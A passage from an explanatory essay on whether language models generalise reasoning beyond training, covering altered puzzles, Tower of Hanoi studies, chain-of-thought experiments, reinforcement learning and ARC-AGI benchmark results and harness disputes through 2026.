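The remaining possibility is that models answer too quickly and would notice the change if they thought for longer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them, and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 58.4% to 48.3%.

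These are different models, so thinking time may not be the only cause. Some of the puzzles are also odd. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur. The river can't be frozen, and the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. Even so, o3 failed on about 40% of the altered puzzles, so a long chain of thought did not guarantee a correct answer.

Tighidet and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. Raising it from low to medium improved accuracy on fictional articles from 87.7% to 89.9%, but accuracy on real articles improved slightly more. The gap between the two was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at both medium and high effort, though these gaps did not differ statistically significantly. High effort gave lower accuracy than medium effort on both kinds of article.

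More thinking can therefore make a model better at changed problems without making it less dependent on familiar ones. It may help more with the riddles, where rereading the question is enough to reveal the change, than with invented articles, which have no single detail to notice. Running the same model on the same riddles with thinking on and off would test this directly.

Something also has to trigger the extra thinking. If De Neys is right, people deliberate when they feel uncertain, so they are unlikely to deliberate over a riddle they think they know. A system that chooses between a fast model and a slow one, as GPT-5 does, could make a similar mistake by sending an altered riddle to the fast model because it looks easy.

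## Problems that need longer solutions than those seen in training

Many tasks need longer solutions as they get harder. Multiplying two numbers, for example, takes more steps when the numbers have more digits. People who have learned a procedure on small cases can usually carry it out on large ones, though they may be slow and make occasional mistakes. Researchers have argued for years about whether neural networks can do the same.

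### New combinations and longer ones

*Compositional generalisation* means handling new combinations of parts that a learner met separately. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a test of it called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). A network reads a command such as "jump twice" and must output the matching actions, JUMP JUMP. Thirteen words and a few rules generate all 20,910 commands. The table shows the best results from the networks they trained.

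| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the particular commands, picked at random | 99.8% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Commands that combine "jump" with other words, after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The networks had seen "walk twice" and "run twice" many times, but most almost always failed on "jump twice". People who learn a new verb can immediately understand it when "twice" is added.

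Lake and Baroni largely solved the "jump" problem in a 2023 study in Nature, using *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many small learning tasks instead of one large one. Each task gave a few examples in an invented language. Words changed meaning from task to task, so the network had to work out their meanings from each task's examples instead of memorising them. On a test of this kind, 25 people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. Meta-learning also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" commands to below 1%.

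On SCAN's longer sequences, however, the new network got everything wrong. Practice with varied languages had taught it to recombine words but not to produce longer sequences than it had in training.

### Complexity instead of length

Samiei and colleagues define reasoning as coping with solutions more complex than any in training, which neither of these tests captures. They illustrate the idea with Roman numerals. Anyone who has seen V, IV and XX a few times can recognise them at a glance. To read LXXXIX, a person has to split it into L, XXX and IX, notice that the I before the X counts as minus one, and add 50, 30 and 9.

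Generalising to greater length is a different problem from recombining familiar parts, as the earlier example of copying a thousand a's showed. Combining "jump" and "twice" involves only two parts, even if the pair is unfamiliar, whereas a numeral can require more steps as it gets longer.

Their measure is the length of the shortest program that turns a problem x into its solution y. This is a form of *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(y | x). A test problem is out of distribution in complexity if its K(y | x) is greater than that of every training problem.

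The formula doesn't fit the example very well. A single short program can convert every Roman numeral, so K(y | x) can never be much greater than the length of that program, however many steps it takes. The same is true of multiplication. Counting steps suits Samiei and colleagues' examples better, and they do this when they compare school arithmetic problems that need two operations with ones that need eight. But a step count measures a program's running time, not its length. Much of the best-known dispute about long solutions depends on the difference between these two measures.

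### The Illusion of Thinking

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, and ten need 1,023.

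In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models this puzzle and three others: swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and ferrying people across a river. They chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty gradually and check every move with a program. They collected 25 attempts at each size and let the main models write up to 64,000 tokens.

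In "The Illusion of Thinking" (Shojaee et al., 2025), every reasoning model tested did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. Non-reasoning models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and sometimes better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on the hardest.

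Two further results seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to produce less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

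### Output limits and an impossible river

Within days Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had measured the wrong thing. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The clearest error was in the river puzzle, in which actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the models still received zero for not solving it.

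Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit allows solutions for only 12 or 13 disks. But most models failed before reaching nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, so the limit can't explain those failures. He attributes them to models choosing to stop early, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

Finally, he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all of their answers were correct. He ran only a few trials. The puzzle is also a standard programming exercise, so the models may well have memorised the program.

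Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They dropped river puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that models typically made their first illegal move early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. This is good evidence against Lawsen's account, because a model that stops to save space leaves the list unfinished but doesn't make illegal moves.

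### How small errors add up

*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* objected that the Apple paper had overlooked mundane explanations. One such explanation is that a longer solution gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the 2ⁿ − 1 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1).

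| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time regardless of the puzzle's size, its chance of solving the whole puzzle drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. So a sudden collapse doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning. If the models already knew what to do but made mistakes in carrying it out, it also makes sense that giving them the solution method didn't help.

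Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, which could cause mistakes, so Shojaee and colleagues switched the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it had solved 18.2% of puzzles of that size.

That result rules out unlucky word choices but not every kind of slip. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, trace errors to small, fixed inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text. When a task involves many similar tokens, these inaccuracies add up until a wrong token wins. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions, q, in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

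accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c measures the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results closely, though it failed completely in one case. It fitted much better than the simple assumption of independent errors, so the table above is only a rough guide. They present their account as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning".

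Accumulated error doesn't obviously explain some of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, with almost perfect accuracy, yet failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves and so leaves little room for slips to accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, but the three-pair version is a centuries-old puzzle about jealous husbands with the characters changed, so the model had probably read its solution many times. This failure looks more like the ones on altered riddles than a problem of length.

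Gary Marcus, who welcomed the Apple paper in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), admitted that many people also go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to solve large, tedious problems. That is a fair complaint about a product, but because many people fail too, the puzzle is a poor test of whether a system reasons as well as people do.

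### What later models did

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, including sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. The models did well on easy versions, but their accuracy dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, past a threshold that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to the others.

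Utsho and colleagues take the sharp drops as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, because they expected real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also explain that small errors compound into a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish brittle rules from real reasoning with small errors. The failure to carry over between puzzles is stronger evidence of brittle rules, since execution errors alone would not make progress so uneven.

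Changing how a language model is used can prevent the collapse in accuracy on longer problems. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system split the task into single moves, called a language model several times for each move, and chose among the answers by vote.

Voting removes most errors when they are independent. If each call is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of nine calls is wrong only about once in 80 million moves, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 99% of the time. The individual calls need be no more accurate than those of a model that fails at eight disks. But the designers had already divided the task into moves, so the result shows reliable execution, not an ability to find a plan.

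Under Oltramari's definition, this result counts for the whole system, not the model alone. A model that slips once in a hundred moves isn't robust on long tasks, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for the remedy, because checking and voting can fix slips but can't supply a method the model lacks.

### Chains of thought trained from scratch

None of these experiments could control the models' training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small language models from scratch, using only strings of letters and operations that transform them. Of the two main operations, one replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC. The other moves the first letter to the end, so LAMP becomes AMPL. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate result.

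Zhao and colleagues then changed the task, the length or the format. The table shows how often the whole written solution was correct when they changed the task.

| Test | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% |
| A new pair, made of operations that each appeared in training | 0.01% |
| A pair with one familiar and one new operation | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

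The second row matters most, because nobody could expect a model to know an operation it had never seen. When the new pair was "move, then move again", the models wrote the intermediate result correctly every time but almost always got the final answer wrong. They apparently fell back on a familiar pair for the second step.

Another test produced the opposite mismatch. Models that had practised "replace, then move" had to do "move, then replace". Every time, they gave the right answer but the wrong intermediate result, so their explanations didn't follow the instructions. The models could repeat the practised steps and still answer correctly because the order doesn't affect the answer (LAMP becomes NZCY either way).

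Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to produce four. Models trained on only one number of steps failed when that number changed. Zhao and colleagues also changed the format of the question by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and insertions reduced it most.

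Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also prove a bound on test error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. When the test problems never occur in training, that distance is at its maximum, and the bound allows any error, including total failure, but doesn't predict that total failure will occur.

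### Does the mirage extend to large models?

The small models had very little variety to learn from. Two operations make only four possible pairs, and training contained three of them. Nothing in those examples shows that the operations are separate and can be combined freely. Lake and Baroni's networks learned to combine words only when they were trained on many different languages, so the small models' failure may have more to do with their narrow training than with chains of thought. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on an enormous number of procedures in different combinations.

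The repair also took surprisingly little data. Adding unseen combinations in a proportion of about 15 per 100,000 was generally enough for the models to handle them. The models had probably already learned the operations and needed only a few examples of the new pairing.

To test whether model size mattered, Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to three billion weights and found the same pattern. They also further trained two existing language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, in the letter world. Both followed similar trends, which is evidence that earlier training on a broad range of text doesn't automatically protect a model. However, training a large model intensively on a few pairs may teach it that only those pairs occur. The experiment shows what such a model does after narrow training, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new task that someone explains in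 ordinary language.

The study is a reason not to treat a chain of thought as proof that a model has a general method. Zhao and colleagues warn that failures may be subtler in real tasks. The study doesn't establish that large models have no general methods, especially since GPT-4 improved so much at base-9 addition after 16 examples.

### Solving each part on its own page

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation of why long chains of thought go wrong. One of their examples is the expression

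add(square(double(2)), 1)

where every result keeps only its last digit. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes all of this as one growing text. The 4 from the first step is still in that text when the model reaches the final addition, which needs only the 6 and the 1. A *recursive language model* starts a separate text for each subproblem. The text for double(2) contains nothing else, and only its answer, 4, goes back to the text for the squaring. That text returns only the 6, so the text for the addition never contains the 4.

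Suppose that in every training example the last step happens to give the same result as the first, as in add(square(double(2)), 8). The first step gives 4, and the last is 6 + 8 = 14, which becomes 4. A model that sees the whole text can get every training example right by copying the first result. Copying is simpler than adding, so a learner that prefers simple rules will choose it. When the 8 changes back to 1, the model answers 4 instead of 7. The recursive model can't learn this shortcut, because the first result isn't in the text it sees at the last step.

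Yang and colleagues prove a more general version. If a rule that reads the whole text is shorter than any rule that fits the training data by reading one page at a time, it must sometimes answer a familiar subproblem differently when the surrounding text changes. If the surrounding text never mattered, the rule would give the same answers when shown each page by itself. It would then fit the training data by reading one page at a time, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than any rule that does so.

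To measure the difference, they trained two small models on the same expressions, one with the full text and one page by page. When the test expressions came from the same distribution as the training expressions, both models became nearly perfect with enough data. The researchers then trained the models only on solutions of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Length of solution, compared with the training limit | Full text | One page at a time |
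|---|---|---|
| Half to the full limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The full-text model's accuracy ended up at about 10%, roughly what guessing a digit would give. The recursive model got worse only when the individual pages also became longer than those in training.

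This contrast probably exaggerates the role of shortcuts. Both models learn a separate marker for each position in the text, and the full-text model had little or no training on positions beyond about 595, which alone could make it fail there.

The experiments with planted shortcuts, one of which came up earlier, are better evidence. In six versions, a feature of the full text, such as whether the answer stood at an odd or even position, pointed to the answer during training but not in the test. The full-text model scored 0.3% to 14.7% in the tests, and 70% to 99% of its answers followed the shortcut. The recursive model scored 86.0% to 99.7%.

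Isolating subproblems requires someone to divide the task, or the model to learn where to divide it, and the guarantee covers only subproblems like those in training. Some questions also depend on context. For example, a model given only "it's too big" could not determine whether "it" was the trophy or the suitcase.

An external memory is another way to handle longer problems. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models that learned to use a memory tool on small problems. On a task that involved following a network of logical steps, they could then solve networks with 1,000 nodes. They generalised much less well to larger Towers of Hanoi puzzles, where the length of the answer grows exponentially with the number of disks.

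### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning made long chains of thought useful, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models new ways to reason or makes them use old ones more often. A common test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt from 2% to 50%. Given 200 attempts, the original model has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and the trained model is almost certain to. If the two models' success rates also converge over many attempts on real problems, the original model could evidently already produce the solutions, and training made them more likely.

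Yue and colleagues reported such a pattern in 2025. Shojaee and colleagues found something similar on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where models with and without thinking did about equally well when allowed the same number of tokens. But thinking models were clearly ahead on the 2024 AIME exam and further ahead on the 2025 one.

The wider gap could mean that harder problems need abilities that only training provides. It could also come from contamination, since models had less chance to see the newer exam. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, while models did worse, which fits the contamination explanation.

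The puzzles partly avoid that problem. On those of medium difficulty, thinking models still did better when the other models could use as many tokens on repeated attempts. But one of the two comparisons was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on and off, so it tested the effect of thinking before answering, not the effect of training. The other comparison, between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, is more relevant to training.

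In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) instead examined the models' internal workings. They used reinforcement learning to teach three small language models noughts and crosses, a game simple enough that every position and its best moves can be listed. Before training, the models chose a best move at most 8% of the time, even with help formatting their answers. After training, they did so 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and set-up.

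Nagar and Tan then examined how the models represented each board. Training made one of the models organise boards much more by how far the game had progressed, which is easy to read from the prompt. Threats, forced moves and symmetry remained weakly represented. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models picked the corresponding move only slightly more than half the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that training rearranged information the models already had and added no new concepts.

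The method may have missed some concepts because it looked for features that a separate program had learned from general web text, where forks in noughts and crosses rarely come up. The models also had at most 1.5 billion weights and practised a single game, so they are a weak guide to much larger models that train on many kinds of problem.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem. On a long task, making an old skill more reliable can have the same effect as learning a new one. By the simple calculation above, a model that is right on 99% of moves has an even chance of completing about six disks. If its accuracy rises to 99.9%, without it learning anything new about the puzzle, it has the same chance of completing about nine disks, which takes roughly eight times as many moves.

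## Unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematics

A model may have read how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, since the method has been in print for over a century. Other problems have no published method. In the ARC-AGI tests, the designers keep the rule of each puzzle or game secret, and the solver has to discover it. In research mathematics, the answer to an open problem is unknown until it is proved. AI systems improved very quickly at both kinds of problem in 2026.

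ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Chollet published version 1 in 2019 alongside his theory of intelligence as efficient learning. His foundation, ARC Prize, released version 2 in March 2025 and version 3 a year later.

### Grids with a hidden rule

Versions 1 and 2 have the same format as ConceptARC, with a few solved pairs of coloured grids and a new grid to complete. Here is an invented puzzle in the style of the easier ones. Dots are black cells, B is blue and R is red.

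```
. . . . .        . . . . .
. B B B .        . B B B .
. B . B .   →    . B R B .
. B B B .        . B B B .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

. . . . . .        . . . . . .
. B B B B .        . B B B B .
. B . . B .   →    . B . . B .
. B . B B .        . B . B B .
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
```

The solver has to complete this grid:

```
. . . . . . . . . .
. B B B B . B B B .
. B . . B . B . . .
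. B . . B . B B B .
. B B B B . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .
```

The blue outline on the left is closed, so the four cells inside it turn red. The outline on the right is open on one side, so the cells inside it stay black.

A different rule also fits both examples: a black cell turns red if it has blue cells directly above, below, left and right of it. No cell in the new grid meets that condition, so this rule would change nothing. Most people would probably pick the first rule because they already think in terms of inside and outside, which is one of the few pieces of basic knowledge the puzzles assume. A careful designer would add a third example to exclude the second.

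Real puzzles have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a version 1 puzzle takes people about 30 seconds on average. A version 2 puzzle takes about 300 seconds, because people may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what shapes symbolise.

Progress on version 1 was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through programs built from hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. That December, ARC Prize reported a high score for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Version 2 was harder, and the winning score in 2025 was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

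### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a small square move, and guess that they control it. They then have to find out what the other shapes do and what finishes the level.

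Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers also left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as keys.

To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program that played both could be less than half the combined length of separate programs for each. If so, the games probably had too much in common. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private", for testing companies' models over the internet, and 55 are for the yearly competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind.

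### Turning actions into a score

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Let h be the typical number of actions among people who finished a level, and a the number the model used. The model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If people typically need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky exploit from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the model finished.

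| What the model does in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes every level in the typical human number of actions | 100% |
| Finishes three levels in that number, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Finishes every level in twice that number | 25% |
| Finishes every level in five times that number | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the last row shows the lowest score for finishing a game. Thinking doesn't count as an action and has no time limit, so the score measures how much *experience* of the game the model needs, in keeping with Chollet's theory, and ignores how much computing it does.

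When ARC Prize (2026) launched version 3 on 25 March, it stated that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. Of the most capable models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%.

The 100% score for people means that every game is solvable. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model could score 0.5% on five-level games by finishing about one tutorial in 13 at human speed and nothing else, or by finishing every tutorial with more than three and a half times as many actions as people needed. The models were very far behind people either way, but the score alone doesn't show whether they failed most tutorials or finished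 them inefficiently.

### From below 1% to 100%

The next table gives a selection of scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, all from 2026.

| Date | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
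| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Version 1 no longer separates the best models. Ten of those on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5%, so the remaining puzzles may be faulty or ambiguous. Doing well on the grids doesn't guarantee doing well on the games. Inkling 2 Small solved more than four fifths of the grids in version 2 but scored less than 3% on the games in version 3. This is consistent with the suspicion, shared by ARC Prize, that training has made models familiar with the grid format.

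Scores in the last column rose from 7.8% to 99.95% in eight weeks, apparently the fastest progress in the series, but some of the rise came from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6's 7.8% and GPT-6's 99.9% came from different set-ups, and admits that TNW itself had compared them without mentioning the difference.

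### The dispute over the harness

A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain. It shows the model the current grid, passes on the model's chosen action and carries the model's written reply forward to the next turn, but not the private chain of thought that came before it.

In July, OpenAI objected to this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It argued that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, had to work out the game afresh at every move because it could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so the model lost its earliest moves too.

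OpenAI changed two settings. It let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

ARC Prize had good reasons for keeping its harness plain. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried those harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. A harness like that contains its designers' ideas about how to play, so a high score is partly due to those ideas.

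The same worry applies to other harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan their moves. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, they scored about 99% on the public games, but if Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played it again and the better score counted. Public games are also a poor test, since anyone can study them. ARC Prize released its own harness that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves.

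According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction both meet these conditions.

When GPT-6 Astra was released in September, ARC Prize therefore tested it both ways, and now publishes both kinds of score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the best standard and adapter scores for Astra and two later models, whose scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

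| Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%. Its 97.7% in ARC Prize's main list evidently comes from a more generous set-up.

The best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than eight months, so adapters don't account for the whole rise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this harness in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, before ARC Prize began to report adapter scores. Astra then scored 62.7%, and Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%.

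### Does kept memory belong to the reasoner?

The people who set the human baseline could remember their plans as they played. A model in the standard harness is in roughly the position of a person who forgets their plans after every key press and has to continue from a few notes. Its score therefore measures both how well it learns a game and how well it writes notes for a reader who remembers nothing else.

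Note-writing is a real ability, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, since it supplies everything needed to solve each game. But writing notes is a different ability from working out how a game works, as Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
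| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort makes little difference to Astra's score. Even with effort set to none, Astra beats its own best standard score by 34 points. A better memory would not have given Astra the ability to understand these games, so it must already have had that ability.

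Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the standard column with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the written reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that thinking in private and then lose it. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and this one would need testing, but it would fit OpenAI's complaint well.

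Whether memory counts as part of the reasoner depends mostly on who wrote its contents. The reasoning Astra keeps consists of its own conclusions about a game it has just met, and nobody at OpenAI put the rules of a secret game there. Oltramari's definition requires a system to gain knowledge from experience, which it could hardly do without retaining such conclusions. A harness that includes an instruction to treat the game as a physics problem is a harder case, because a person supplied the strategy. The adapter score is the better guide to whether the system people actually use can cope with a new game.

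The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, because it treats every model the same way. The adapters preserve reasoning that is hidden from ARC Prize, so testers who want to know how a model reached its moves have to rely on the moves themselves and whatever notes the model writes openly.

### How Astra played

In its open notes in the standard harness, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. In a game about arms that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning an ordered series of changes to the arms of colours 8 and 10. In another game, it recorded the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

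ARC Prize also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added a program for combat when the guards turned out to matter, another for moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened on screen. This resembles the separate world model that Bengio and Hu recommended in 2023, except that the model built it during the game, without a designer dividing the network in advance. The human testers had neither code nor scratch paper, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

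Astra also needed little experience. In its maximum-effort run with the adapter, which scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so this compares Astra with the more successful players. ARC Prize had expected that AI would eventually solve the games but would still explore much more than people do. Instead, it found that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

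Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The competition of 2026

Anyone can test a commercial model, but few people can see how it works or what went into its training. The yearly ARC Prize competition is more open. Entrants must publish their code, and they cannot use GPT or Claude because the test runs without internet access.

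ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on version 2, the threshold for a grand prize that had gone unclaimed since 2024. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the version 3 competition with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for version 3 remains unclaimed because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, it requires a score of 100%.

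*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems, which uses an openly available Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on modest hardware. In the games, each agent tries a short batch of actions to test a guess about the rules. It then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out and which scripts it might reuse. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in those files or in the text it is currently reading. On the competition's public leaderboards, it scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

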